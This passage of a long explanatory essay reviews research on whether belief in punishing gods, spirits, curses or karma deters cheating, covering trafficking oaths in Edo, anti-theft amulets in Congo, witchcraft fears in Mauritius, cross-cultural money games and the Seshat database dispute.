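The number of Nigerian women reaching Italy by boat rose from 1,500 in 2014 to more than 11,000 in 2016, according to UN migration agency figures that Nwaubani quotes. It later fell, but the Oba's declaration was not the only possible cause. In February 2017 Italy agreed to help Libya's coastguard stop migrant boats, and arrivals from all countries were already falling that summer, months before the declaration. In June 2018 a new Italian government began closing its ports to rescue ships.

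Traffickers can also change their routes. AFP reports that the Atlantic route from West Africa to Europe has revived since 2023, so some women who would once have landed in Italy may now land in Spain. Interviews in *Understanding Violence against Women Irregular Migrants Who Arrive in Spain* describe the same kind of ritual, with blood and hair taken to seal the agreement. EUAA's *Traffickers, recruitment and modus operandi* also lists the Gulf countries among the destinations.

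To isolate the declaration's effect, researchers would have to count women on every route before and after March 2018, and compare those from Edo with those from parts of Nigeria where the Oba has no authority. This would be difficult because about nine in ten Nigerian women trafficked to Europe come from Edo, leaving few others to compare them with.

The reasons for leaving Nigeria also remain. In EUAA's *Return and long-term reintegration of victims of trafficking*, Adeyinka describes returned women who ask for help, get turned away and conclude that no help is available. Traffickers then offer them another chance to go abroad.

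### A ritual against theft

In eastern Congo, shopkeepers pay for rituals on their own behalf. Butinda, Lameke and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior*, studied beer sellers in the villages of North Kivu, in a region where more than a hundred armed groups operate and the state is too weak to protect property. The sellers recorded their sales, purchases, stock and thefts daily in a phone app for two years. On an average day in the ten weeks or so before the experiment, 9.3% of sellers expected a theft the next day, but only about 2% had one. The sellers kept little stock and often ran out, which lost them business.

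Many sellers wanted an anti-theft ritual, in which a practitioner asks the ancestors to put protective power into an object. The seller hides this amulet in the shop and has to meet certain conditions, such as telling nobody about it and not stealing from or fighting with anyone. Sellers can't be sure they have met every condition, so they expect the protection to wear off. A seller who is robbed can also blame a broken condition instead of the ancestors, which protects belief in the ritual. The best rituals cost up to $50, in a country where the average income is about $250 a year.

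The researchers offered all 44 sellers a free ritual in July and August 2017, roughly one seller a day in random order, so they could compare sellers who had already been to the ritual with those still waiting. They classed as believers the 30 sellers who had reported having a working amulet on at least one day in the 75 days before the experiment. They classed the other 14 as non-believers, though they also went to the ritual. The researchers estimated each effect in two ways, so the results below are given as ranges.

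| Outcome after the ritual | Believers | Non-believers |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a theft | down 4.5 to 4.8 points from 13%, not statistically significant | up 3.6 to 4.7 points from 1% |
| Actual theft | no clear change | no clear change |
| Bottles bought | up | no clear change |
| Bottles in stock | up, clearly so in one estimate | no increase |
| Brands out of stock | down 5.3 to 6.3 points from 13% | no clear change |
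| Revenue | up about 5 to 11% | no clear change |

After a strict correction for testing several outcomes at once, the rise in believers' revenue is still significant in both estimates, but the fall in brands out of stock is not. Because sellers keep about a quarter of their revenue as profit, Butinda and colleagues calculate an average of $78 in extra profit over three months, more than the $40 to $50 that the ritual would have cost. The gains varied widely between shops, though, and only nine sellers would have earned back the price of the ritual.

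Belief in protective ancestors brought the seller's exaggerated estimate of the risk of theft closer to the truth. Thefts did not fall, and the ritual could hardly have frightened thieves, since it took place in a town away from the village and the amulet stayed hidden. Suppose an extra crate worth $20 would bring in $1.20 of profit a day. A seller who puts the daily chance of losing it to a thief at 9% expects to lose $1.80 a day and does not buy it. At 5%, the expected loss is $1, and the seller buys it. The real chance was nearer 1% or 2%, so the crate was worth buying even before the ritual.

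The evidence for this explanation is weakest on expected theft, which did not fall significantly in the experimental estimates. Over a longer period, up to November 2017, the share of believers who expected a theft the next day did fall significantly, from 9.3% to 5.3%, but that result comes from a simple comparison of days before and after the ritual. The timing is also odd, because purchases rose within days while the fear of theft took more than a week to ease. In weekly calls, many sellers said they had doubted the ritual at first and bought only a little extra. When nobody stole it, they bought more. The ritual may have given them just enough confidence to run a test, from which they learned that theft was rare.

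The non-believers are of limited use as a comparison because they did not overestimate the risk of theft. Before the experiment, they expected a theft on 2.1% of days and suffered one on 2.8%, so the amulet might not have changed their behavior even if they had believed in it. In one of the three districts, the amulet was also supposed to bring good luck, which could have encouraged believers to stock more regardless of how they saw the risk of theft. The study had only 14 non-believers, too few to separate these possibilities.

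### Fear of an envious neighbour

In Mauritius, people who do well may have reason to hide their success, because an envious neighbour might pay someone to curse them. Mauritius is a high-income country, but sorcerers and healers advertise at bus stops and on social media. In *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, Willard, Rosun and colleagues (2025) tested whether people there connect misfortune with showing off.

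In late 2022, researchers read three short stories to each of 292 people they met on the street. In each story, someone comes into money or wins a place at a foreign school, and then falls ill, wrecks a car or breaks both legs. Before the misfortune, the character either brags, fails to help relatives who need money, or keeps quiet and spends carefully. Listeners rated possible causes of the misfortune on a seven-point scale.

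Bragging raised the rating of witchcraft as a cause by 0.44 points but made no clear difference to the rating of God. Failing to help relatives raised the rating of God by 0.26 points and barely changed the rating of witchcraft. These differences are small, and on average people thought both causes unlikely. But when asked whether someone else who behaved the same way would come to similar harm, they gave higher ratings for both the braggart and the selfish character than for the discreet one. Boasting about a car does not physically cause broken legs, so some people seem to have had a supernatural cause in mind even if they would not name it.

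Unlike a god who watches over fairness, a feared neighbour is believed to curse people because he feels slighted, and the curse need not be just. It is also unclear whether the norm it supports helps anyone cooperate. In these stories, the braggart risked witchcraft but the character who refused to share did not, although some anthropologists have argued that fear of envy makes rich people share. A person can avoid the curse by hiding money just as well as by giving it away. Willard and colleagues cite other research in which people passed up opportunities because they feared what others might do to them, which leaves everybody poorer.

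People who show envy also risk being suspected of witchcraft. In a 2018 study, Willard and colleagues told 445 Hindus about a man who had moved his business. When he took food home for his wife to cook, 8% said or hinted that he was doing witchcraft. That rose to 37% if the story added that he envied a more successful rival. When he took offerings to a temple, the figures were 10% and 31%. People expected a man who did practise magic to lose his good name, so a person in Mauritius has reason to hide both success and envy of others.

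The studies asked people to judge invented characters, so they show what people expect to follow from bragging, not whether people brag less. Trust in the community was low whichever story people heard, and Willard and colleagues did not find that the bragging story lowered it.

### Who can use the threat

*Oath Taking in Edo* (2019) describes the oaths that traffickers use as a misappropriated part of a native justice system. People in Benin City still use threats of supernatural punishment against ordinary crime. The Mail & Guardian reported that about 40 worshippers of the goddess Ayelala walked down a main street one evening, chanting curses because someone had robbed a shop. A local driver said that if the thief did not own up, they could die or get a mysterious illness.

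The robbed shopkeeper and the madam both rely on fear of a spirit, which works the same way whether the claim is fair or extortionate. The madams' use of priests fits the social-control account, since they paid for a threat to make other people comply. Chisholm (2022) calls it spiritual abuse when people with spiritual power strengthen their position at the expense of someone in need. The Oba also had spiritual power, but he used it to release the victims, which he could do because the priests accepted that he ranked above them. In Mauritius, where anyone can hire a sorcerer in secret, no single ruler could lift the curses. Whoever controls the belief benefits from the fear, and people who want to change the norm may have to win over that person before they can persuade the believers.

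## Money games with believers, and reminders of God

People who fear an ordeal by hot iron or a priest's curse usually have other things to fear, such as a hostile judge or a locked door. To isolate the effect of believing in a supernatural punisher, researchers use games for small sums of money, which they can run in much the same way in a fishing village in Brazil and a hunters' camp in Tanzania. Each player sits alone and nobody will learn what he did, so fear of other people should hardly matter. If those who believe in a watchful, punishing god still play more fairly, the belief may be the reason.

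### A game in which nobody can catch a cheat

In the random allocation game, a player has 30 coins, two cups and a die with two outcomes, black and white. One cup is for the player and the other is for a stranger in a distant town who shares his religion. For each coin, he chooses a cup in his head and then rolls the die. He should put the coin in the cup he chose if the die lands on black, and in the other cup if it lands on white. Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, set the total stakes across each player's games at about a day's wage.

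A player can cheat by telling himself, when the die lands on white, that he had chosen the other cup. Even a hidden camera would not catch him, because he made the choice in his head.

The number of coins in each cup is weak evidence of whether any one player cheated. An honest player has an even chance of putting each coin in either cup, so on average he puts 15 in the stranger's. About 5% of honest players will put in 10 or fewer by chance. A player who ignores the die for one coin in five and keeps that coin gives the stranger 12 on average, and has a 29% chance of giving 10 or fewer. If 10 players in 100 cheat like this, about three cheaters and four honest players will finish at 10 or below, so an experimenter who accused everyone in that range would be wrong more often than right.

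Averages are much more informative. In 19 out of 20 groups of 100 honest players, the average will be within about half a coin of 15, so luck is unlikely to explain an average of 14. Players who ignore the die in their own favour for a share *f* of their coins give the stranger 15(1 − *f*) on average, so an average of 14 suggests that the group did this for about one coin in 15. Researchers can therefore compare how much groups with different beliefs cheat, even though they can't identify individual cheats.

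### Eight communities, then fifteen

Purzycki's team played this game with 591 people in eight communities. The players included Hindus in Fiji and Mauritius, Christians on an island at the mouth of the Amazon, Buddhists in Siberia, and Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who played for maize instead of cash. Each person also played a second version, with one cup for a believer from their own community and the other for the distant stranger. The player could not gain from this version, so any cheating would show favouritism towards neighbours.

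In each place, the researchers first asked people about the gods and spirits they knew. They then picked the one closest to a moralising god, meaning a god that people believe watches how they treat each other and punishes bad behaviour. Where they could, they also picked a local spirit that cared less about how people treated each other, such as a garden spirit on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu. Some of the gods they picked as moralising did not fit that description well. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan describes the Hadza god Haine as having little or no power and no interest in human affairs, and many Hadza told the researchers that they did not know what Haine could do.

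After the games, the players answered four yes-or-no questions about each god. Two were about punishment, and asked whether the god ever punishes people for their behaviour and whether it can influence what happens to them after they die. The other two were about knowledge, and asked whether the god can see into people's hearts and whether it can see what they are doing in a distant town. *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016) reported as its main result that the more punishing and knowing players thought their moralising god was, the more coins they gave the distant stranger, at the expense of themselves and their neighbours. Dominic Johnson, who had argued with Krüger that fear of a god deters cheats, called this the "most explicit evidence yet" for his view.

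*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people. It also added a dictator game, in which players divided 10 coins between the two cups as they liked, without rolling a die. The researchers averaged the four answers into one score from 0 to 1. When the score for the moralising god was 1 rather than 0, the odds that a coin went to the stranger were 26% higher if the other cup was the player's own, and 22% higher if it was a neighbour's.

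If players with a score of 0 gave the stranger 13.5 of the 30 coins, a 26% rise in the odds would raise that to about 15.2. Belief in a god who watches and punishes was therefore associated with a difference of less than two coins. The effect is small, but it would be enough to take a group from mild cheating to none.

The table shows how the stranger's share changed as each rating went from its lowest to its highest value, with other differences between players held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

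| Belief | Odds ratio, player's own cup | Odds ratio, neighbour's cup | Dictator game, player's own cup | Dictator game, neighbour's cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralising god watches and punishes | 1.26 | 1.22 | +1.25 coins | +0.89 coins |
| Local spirit watches and punishes | 1.07 | 0.99 | +0.57 coins | −0.04 coins |
| Moralising god rewards | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.49 coins | −0.27 coins |

Only the first row shows a clear effect, and the sizes there are uncertain. The estimate is 1.25 coins, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.24.

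The extra fairness did not reliably extend to people of other religions. When the second cup in the die game was for one of them, the score made no clear difference. In the dictator game, a higher score was associated with about 1.2 more coins for the outsider, but only after Lang and colleagues adjusted for how close and similar players felt to that group. Perhaps people think their god protects only fellow believers. People who take their god seriously may also be loyal to their own religion for reasons unrelated to punishment.

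### Watching, punishing, rewarding and caring

A god can deter cheating only if believers think the god will know about it and punish it. The games provide little evidence about which of these beliefs matters more. Lang and colleagues combined the two in one score, and at some sites the most common score was the maximum. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data from the same project, treating the two beliefs separately. Both were generally associated with fairer play, but the association was clearer for knowledge than for punishment.

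Reward seems to matter less, a conclusion that UBC's *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature* draws from the 2016 results and that Lang and colleagues drew from their own. But the researchers measured reward badly. They asked how often the god helps people or rewards them for good behaviour, and players found it strange to say that God does so "a few times per month". The team then changed the scale, but on part of Tanna a translation error made two of the new options almost identical. Errors like these tend to hide real relationships, so the games' evidence that reward doesn't matter is weaker than their evidence that punishment and watching do.

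National crime figures also suggest that the threat of hell matters more than the promise of heaven. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, found less crime in countries where more people believe in hell, and more crime where more people believe in heaven. This is only weak support, because countries differ in many other ways, including how well their police record crime.

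The most surprising result concerns what the god cares about. In the earlier analyses, players who said that their god thought it important to punish theft, lying and murder did not reliably play more fairly. A fixed list of three crimes may be a poor way to measure what people believe, so Bendixen and colleagues used the answers players had given in their own words when asked what angers the god. For each player, they calculated the share of answers about acts that help or harm other people. They had data from about 1,030 players for each version of the die game and about 1,070 for each version of the dictator game.

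In the die game with the player's own cup, people at four sites were around 5 percentage points more likely to give a coin to the stranger if they listed only moral offences than if they listed none, a difference of 1.5 coins out of 30. But the data from those sites are also consistent with little or no effect, and the average differences elsewhere were close to zero or slightly negative. In the version with the neighbour's cup, there was almost no difference. In the dictator game, Hadza who listed only moral offences seemed more likely to give the stranger nothing, though that estimate is very uncertain. Bendixen and colleagues also tested whether moral concern matters only in a god who punishes and knows a great deal. They found no good evidence of this, but say they had too few players to rule it out.

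This is a problem for the deterrence account, because a god who does not mind cheating should not deter it. One possible explanation is that players did not see the game as something their god judges, but Bendixen and colleagues got much the same result when they counted only answers about sharing and exchange, which are closer to the game. A better explanation may be that people list what comes to mind first. Someone who says that God hates missed prayers probably thinks that God also hates theft, so people with very different lists may expect the same punishment for cheating.

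The character of a spirit may still matter in more extreme cases. Some Mauritians describe the *nam*, the spirits of the dead, as ancestors who like offerings and dislike bad deeds, while others connect them with sorcery and say they enjoy seeing people harmed. PsyPost's *Sorcery practices linked to selfish behavior and rule breaking for personal enrichment* reports that people who connected the *nam* with sorcery broke the rules of the die game more. Only 65 people played, but the result is consistent with people taking a spirit's tastes into account.

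### Why the answers don't prove that belief causes fairness

Players answered the questions about their god after the games, so cheating may have influenced their beliefs. Someone who has just taken a few extra coins may prefer to think of God as lenient. Upbringing could also produce the pattern. Strict parents may teach a child both to fear God and to follow rules, and that habit of following rules would be enough to explain fair play.

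People may also model their gods on their own sense of justice. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers Nicolas Baumard and Pascal Boyer argue that moral intuitions evolved first and that people built the idea of religious punishment on them. On this view, a person who already thinks cheats deserve to suffer will find it natural to believe in a god who agrees.

Lang and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, family size, worries about food, and how close players felt to the people who would receive the coins. They did not measure conscientiousness, so they could not adjust for it. Their results count against one simple alternative explanation, that agreeable people both say yes to questions and share their coins. Such people would also have said yes about the local spirit, but belief in a punishing local spirit was not associated with fairer play towards the distant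 stranger.

Other teams have looked for the same link and not found it. Bendixen and colleagues cite Ge and colleagues, who ran money games in several communities and found no clear connection between belief in supernatural punishment and donations. Ge and colleagues thought reputation better explained why people gave.

Researchers cannot settle the matter with a randomized experiment, because they cannot randomly assign belief in a god. They can only change whether people are thinking about the god they already believe in.

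### Reminding people of God

The psychologists Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. They asked 50 people to arrange jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, the words included religious ones such as "divine", "sacred" and "God". Each person then divided $10 with a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. A second experiment used adults from outside the university. Religious words raised the average gift from $2.56 to $4.56, but words such as "police", "court" and "contract" raised it almost as much, to $4.44.

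Psychologists call such an indirect reminder a prime. Researchers have failed to reproduce many famous priming results from that period, and they have had trouble reproducing this one too. In 2015 Gomes and McCullough reran the dictator game with more people and an analysis plan they had published in advance, and found that the religious words made no difference.

Shariff and colleagues combined 93 studies of religious primes, with 11,653 participants, and found that the primes affected behaviour overall but had no reliable effect on people who were not religious. Van Elk and colleagues then applied two methods of correcting for unpublished failed experiments, and the effect remained under only one of them.

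Part of the problem may be that a reminder can change the behaviour of only a few people. It should have no effect on unbelievers and little on believers who would have been generous anyway. If 60% of players believe in God and half of them would have shared fairly without a reminder, it could influence only the other half, or 30% of all players. If each of those players gives 2 more coins out of 10, the average rises by 0.6 coins. Gifts in these games typically vary by about 2.5 coins around the average, so an experimenter would need roughly 270 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Shariff and Norenzayan's first experiment had about 25 in each. Experiments that small will usually miss a realistic effect, and when they do detect one, they will overestimate it.

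Open reminders of religion have increased giving more reliably than hidden ones. In 2018 Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough compared the two in online dictator games. The hidden reminder did not increase giving, even among religious people, while the open one had a small effect on religious people only. In a separate set of dictator games, also large and with plans fixed in advance, people played once and then again while thinking about God. Believers gave more the second time and non-believers did not. The reminder moved selfish offers towards an equal split but did not change offers that were already fair. This is consistent with the idea that belief matters only when a person has it in mind and is tempted to do wrong. But in the same experiments, people who saw God as more punitive were not more generous, which does not fit that idea.

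The field researchers also tried religious reminders. In Mauritius, Purzycki and colleagues had some people play in a room of a Hindu temple and others in a restaurant. Brazilian players sat next to an open Bible with a wooden cross on it, and Siberian players had a Buddhist lucky charm in front of the cups. These reminders had no overall effect across the sites. Similarly, Lang and colleagues found that in games with distant believers, players reminded of the moralising god gave no more than players who had no reminder, though they gave somewhat more than players reminded of a local spirit.

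Lang and colleagues suggest that the reminder had little effect because most believers were already close to an even split. They add that the labels on the cups mentioned religion, which may have reminded everyone. Both explanations are reasonable, but before analysing the data the researchers had predicted that the reminder would work. The moralising god did raise giving slightly in the die game when the other cup was for someone of a different religion, where they had expected no effect.

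It also matters whether people are thinking of a punishing or a forgiving God. Reason's *Belief in Hell Makes People Act Better* describes an experiment in which Christian students spent ten minutes writing about either God's forgiveness or God's punishment of sins, and then did a task in which they could cheat. Those who wrote about punishment cheated considerably less. This comparison alone can't show whether writing about punishment reduced cheating or writing about forgiveness increased it. DeBono and colleagues concluded in 2017 that thinking about a forgiving God increases dishonesty, so writing about forgiveness probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

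#### Earth spirits among the Ik

The Ik live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. They became notorious in the 1970s, when an anthropologist who had visited them during a famine described them as a loveless people who had given up sharing. Today they say it is good to share with those in need, and many believe that earth spirits bring trouble to people who don't.

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers gave 120 Ik adults 2,000 shillings each, about a day's wage, to divide with an unknown member of their community. The players were split into four groups of 30. The first group was told nothing more, and the second heard that the other person was in need. The third answered questions, before dividing the money, about whether the spirits punish people who do not share. The fourth did both: they heard about the need and answered the questions.

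Players in the plain version gave 23% of the money on average. Mentioning only the recipient's need or only the spirits made no statistically significant difference, but mentioning both did. Bendixen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a reminder of supernatural punishment increases giving. This slightly overstates the result, because the clear difference was between players who heard about both the spirits and the need and players who heard about neither. Isolating the effect of the spirits requires comparing gifts to a needy person with and without the questions about spirits, and 30 players per version are too few to measure that difference well. Players could also pick up hints from the questions about what a good person would do.

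Still, the combination might work because Ik norms are about sharing with people in need, not about giving half of a windfall to just anyone. A player who keeps all the money rather than sharing it with an unknown neighbour may not think he has done anything the spirits would punish. Of the 60 players who answered the questions, 46 said the spirits cause trouble for people who don't share, and only 28 said they bring good fortune to those who do.

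#### Pictures of eyes

If people behave better because they feel watched, pictures of eyes might work as well as belief in a god. *Religion and Morality* summarises Norenzayan's theory that moralising gods served as an "eye in the sky" among strangers who could otherwise cheat unseen. In 2006 Bateson, Nettle and Roberts put pictures above an honesty box in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks with eyes as in weeks with flowers. But in 2017 Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity and found no overall effect. Two years later, Dear and colleagues pooled experiments on antisocial acts such as littering and theft, and found that eyes reduced them by about a third. Pictures of eyes may therefore discourage people from breaking rules without making them more generous. Purzycki and colleagues kept eyes and human figures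 out of their religious reminders, so that any effect would have to come from the religion.

### Karma as a punisher

People who believe in karma expect to be punished and rewarded for what they do, but many of them do not think that anybody is in charge. This makes karma a useful comparison with God, because it can involve a threat of punishment without anyone watching. In the repeated dictator games described above, thinking about karma raised giving among those who believe in it, including Hindus, Buddhists, Christians and non-religious Americans. As with thinking about God, only selfish offers changed.

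Belief in karma can also give people a reason not to help, since it implies that a poor person may have earned their poverty. *How Karma Harms and Helps Generosity Toward Those in Need* (2025) tested this with 6,049 people in India, Singapore and the United States. Thinking about karma reliably increased gifts only to people whose need was not their own fault. It also led givers to put less weight on the size of the need and more on its cause. The belief may therefore enforce a rule about whom to help.

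Deterrence also depends on people's credence that they themselves will be punished. In 2025, the psychologist Cindel White and colleagues asked believers in karma to describe how it works in people's lives. According to TIME's *Why We Think We Deserve Good Karma*, they tended to see their own good fortune as deserved and other people's misfortune as just punishment. The bias also appeared in India and Singapore, though it was weaker there than in the United States. Someone who thinks of karma mainly as something that happens to other people may be sure that it exists and still not fear it.

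### Leaving punishment to God

Johnson and Krüger thought a punishing god had the advantage of sparing people the trouble of punishing. But if believers leave punishment to God, wrongdoers will have less to fear from their neighbours. In *Outsourcing punishment to God*, Laurin, Shariff and colleagues (2012) tested this in five small studies, most of which used Fehr and Fischbacher's bystander game. In this version, the first player had 20 dollars to divide and the bystander had 10.

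In the first study, 20 students imagined that they were the bystander. Those who believed more strongly that God controls events said they would spend less on punishing. In the second, 55 students played with real money. Some answered questions about God before the game and others after it. Belief in a controlling God was associated with less punishment only among those who answered the questions before the game, so the belief seems to have mattered only when it was on their minds.

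In a third study, 72 Americans said how much tax money they would want the government to spend on catching and punishing an executive who had stolen from his company to pay for gambling. Among those who had just answered the questions about God, believers in a controlling God wanted less spent than those who did not believe in one. Among the rest, believers wanted more spent, which Laurin and colleagues had not expected and suspect was a fluke.

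The last two studies looked at why belief in a controlling God might reduce punishment. People who held this belief were more likely to agree that punishing moral failings is "up to our maker, not other human beings". In another bystander game with 76 people, those who agreed with this view punished less, again only if they had answered the questions before playing. Thinking that wrongdoers deserved no punishment or had no free will did not explain the difference.

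In the first three studies, people who called themselves more religious tended to punish more once Laurin and colleagues accounted for belief in a controlling God. This could explain why earlier research on religion and punishment gave mixed results. But the findings are fragile because most religious people believe in a controlling God. To separate the effects of religiosity and this belief, the analysis has to rely on the few people who are high on one and low on the other, and a sample of 20 or 55 students does not contain many of them. Several of the key results also only just reached statistical significance.

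A more recent experiment by Zhou, Baimel and White (2025), *Outsourcing punishment to karma*, gives the idea better support. The researchers fixed their plan in advance and recruited 1,603 adults in the United States and Singapore. Adults prompted to think about karma were less inclined to punish a selfish player. Because the prompt came from the experimenters, differences in upbringing or temperament cannot easily explain the result.

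People may also prefer to leave punishment to karma because human punishers make themselves unpopular. In the three studies of *Third-party punishment, vigilante justice, or karma?*, with 3,430 participants, people viewed punishment by a human third party much more negatively than supernatural punishment. A neighbour who fines a cheat may look like a busybody or a vigilante, a risk he avoids by leaving the punishment to karma.

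None of these experiments tested whether wrongdoers notice that other people have become less willing to punish. If they do, the believers' restraint can lead some of them to cheat. In the earlier example, where people catch one cheat in ten, cheating is unprofitable for anyone whose credence in the god is above 0.1. If believers relax and catch only one cheat in twenty, the expected fine falls from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.15. Someone with a credence of 0.12 then has reason to cheat, although his belief has not changed.

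An unbeliever also gains from this, since the fine was the only penalty he took seriously. Laurin and colleagues recognise this danger and answer that members of successful religions watch for unbelief itself, using rituals that unbelievers would find too demanding to fake. Believers could then spend less effort on catching each cheat, but they would still have to put time and effort into the rituals and monitor who takes part.

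## Did punishing gods come before large societies?

If belief in a watchful god makes people slightly fairer in a money game, it may have had a large effect on whole societies over many centuries, or none at all. Atkinson, Latham and Watts point out in *Are Big Gods a big deal in the emergence of big groups?* that laboratory and survey results are only part of the evidence needed to show that such gods helped large-scale cooperation to evolve. Historians and anthropologists have tried to supply another part by working out whether belief in such gods came before large societies.

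### What the theory predicts

Ara Norenzayan and colleagues try to explain how human groups grew so large. Until about 12,000 years ago, most people lived in small groups, where they could cooperate with relatives and with neighbours who returned favours. In a large group, most people are strangers, and news about who cheats becomes unreliable. Yet some groups grew into cities and states within a few thousand years, too fast for much genetic change.

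Over the same period, a few religions spread across most of the world. Many of them have what Norenzayan calls Big Gods, who are powerful, know what people do and care how they treat each other. Norenzayan and colleagues argue that belief in these gods and the growth of large societies reinforced each other. Strangers who feared the same god could trade with each other and fight side by side without anyone having to watch them. *The Worth of an Angry God*, in Nautilus, describes people who had cooperated only with their clan beginning to cooperate with the whole village, which makes them stronger against rivals. Successful groups then spread their religion by conquering their neighbours, attracting migrants, having more children or being copied by others.

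If belief in Big Gods helped societies grow, these gods should often appear before or during that growth. But Norenzayan and colleagues also allow that a group might grow first and then adopt a Big God, which helps to hold it together. They add that religion is only one of several routes to large-scale cooperation, so a few large societies without Big Gods would not refute their hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if Big Gods nearly always appeared after societies had grown and those societies did no better after adopting them.

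### Gods, taxes and police in 186 societies

Anthropologists' records show that powerful moralising gods appear in fewer than 10% of the smallest societies but are widespread among the largest. The anthropologist Lorna Marshall wrote in 1962 that hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari corrected or avenged wrongs against each other themselves, rather than leaving them to their god Gao!na.

In 2005, Dominic Johnson tested whether belief in supernatural punishment is linked to cooperation, using the database of 186 societies that Bourrat and colleagues later used to study belief in witches and spirits. He measured supernatural punishment by belief in a moralising high god, a creator or supreme ruler of the world who is active in human affairs and supports human morality. According to Bourrat and colleagues, Johnson found that this belief was associated with taxation, policing and some, but not all,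 measures of obedience to norms. Only two of the associations remained after he controlled for region and the influence of the main world religions.

Those adjustments matter because a kingdom can adopt both a god and a tax system from the same neighbour. If ten kingdoms in one region did so, gods and taxes would appear together ten times, even though neither caused the other.

The link with policing is also hard to interpret. Societies with gods who punish cheats had more police, although such gods are supposed to save people the trouble of punishing cheats themselves. Perhaps large societies needed both, or perhaps rulers with police also promoted a god who backed them up. Bourrat and colleagues, who found no such pattern for individual conduct, suggest that the link between high gods and enforcement by institutions may be special. Johnson's data describe each society at one moment, so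 they cannot show whether the god or the institution came first.

### Working backwards from a family tree of languages

The psychologist Joseph Watts and colleagues tried to work out the order of events in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (2015). They studied 96 Austronesian cultures, whose related languages are spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island. They separated belief in a moralising high god from belief in broad supernatural punishment, which covers any spirit, ancestor or force that punishes selfish behaviour. Earlier tests had tended to combine the two.

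The data came from *Pulotu*, a database of Austronesian religion that links each culture to a dated family tree of languages. Suppose two languages split 2,000 years ago, and the speakers of both fear punishing ancestors, but only one group has a paramount chief. The simplest guess is that their parent culture already had the fear and that the chiefdom developed later, on one branch. A computer model applies this reasoning to the whole tree and estimates whether complex politics arose more often where the belief already existed.

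Watts and colleagues found that broad supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity. Belief in supreme moral gods emerged after complex cultures had formed, as Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* reported. This supports Johnson and Krüger's original idea that any feared spirit is enough, and counts against the claim that only a supreme god could hold a large society together.

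One weakness of the method is that nobody observed the beliefs of the people at the branching points. It also handles inherited beliefs better than borrowed ones, and islanders borrowed gods from traders and missionaries. Watts and colleagues suspect that high gods spread through contact between complex societies.

Norenzayan and colleagues reply that Big Gods are one end of a continuum. Most Pacific chiefdoms had no moralising high god, but they had *tapu*, sacred prohibitions with supernatural penalties, which may have kept people loyal to chiefs and obedient to increasingly demanding norms. This is a fair reading of the Austronesian results, but it makes the theory harder to test because almost every society has some belief that falls on the continuum.

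### The dispute over the Seshat database

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues examined the question with a much larger set of records in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They used Seshat, a database in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. The data covered 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, with 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural punishment for immoral acts. They concluded that moralising gods usually appeared only after a society had grown past about a million people. According to Scimex's *Belief in moral gods didn't bring us together*, they also suggested that such gods may have helped hold together existing empires of many peoples.

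The problem was in the older records. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that the database listed belief in moralising gods as unknown or suspected unknown for 490 of the 801 observations (61%). Whitehouse and colleagues' code changed all of these to known absences, and their article did not mention it.

In year 100, the people of a hypothetical valley begin to fear a god who punishes theft, and their population then grows. Nobody there can write until year 500, when a priest carves the god's threat on a temple wall.

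| Year | Population | Actual belief in the god | Evidence today | Entry if "unknown" becomes "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | no | none | absent |
| 100 | 5,000 | yes | none | absent |
| 200 | 50,000 | yes | none | absent |
| 300 | 500,000 | yes | none | absent |
| 400 | 1,000,000 | yes | none | absent |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | yes | inscription | present |

In reality, belief in the god came before the population grew 200-fold. In the last column, the belief appears only after that growth has stopped. If the researcher leaves the first five entries as unknown, the belief could have begun at any time up to year 500, so the data don't show which came first. Missing evidence can make a belief look younger than it is, but not older.

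Whitehouse and colleagues could compare the periods before and after punishing gods first appeared in the records of 12 regions. For 11 of them, the database had no definite information on whether such gods were present in any earlier century. The exception was the Middle Yellow River valley in China, where they were known to be absent for one century. In Hawai'i, the gods first appear in the data when Europeans who could write about them arrived, but comparisons with other Polynesian peoples suggest that Hawaiians had feared punishing spirits long before.

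Beheim and colleagues then dated the gods' first appearance in each of the 12 regions one century earlier. In the original analysis, social complexity had grown faster in the 700 years before the gods appeared than in the 700 years after. With the new dates, it grew faster afterwards.

A single century could do this because of how the database treated conquest. When an empire took over the Deccan in India, for example, the region's entry changed from a society of a few thousand people to one of around 20 million, and the conquerors' god entered the record at the same time. The result therefore depended heavily on whether this jump fell just before or just after the god's arrival. Conquerors or missionaries brought the first recorded moralising god to six of the 12 regions. When Beheim and colleagues left those six out, growth before and after the gods did not differ clearly, and the gods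 came first again only with a shift of 300 years.

Beheim and colleagues also estimated, from the known observations alone, that moralising gods had emerged about 960 years before their first appearance in the data. This estimate deserves caution because the figures they give imply that only about a dozen of the 311 known observations were absences. A model fitted to data with so few absences will tend to estimate a high probability of moralising gods everywhere, including in small societies. The group also included Norenzayan and several others who had developed the theory being challenged. They showed convincingly that the data could not support the million-person threshold, but made a much weaker case that the gods came first.

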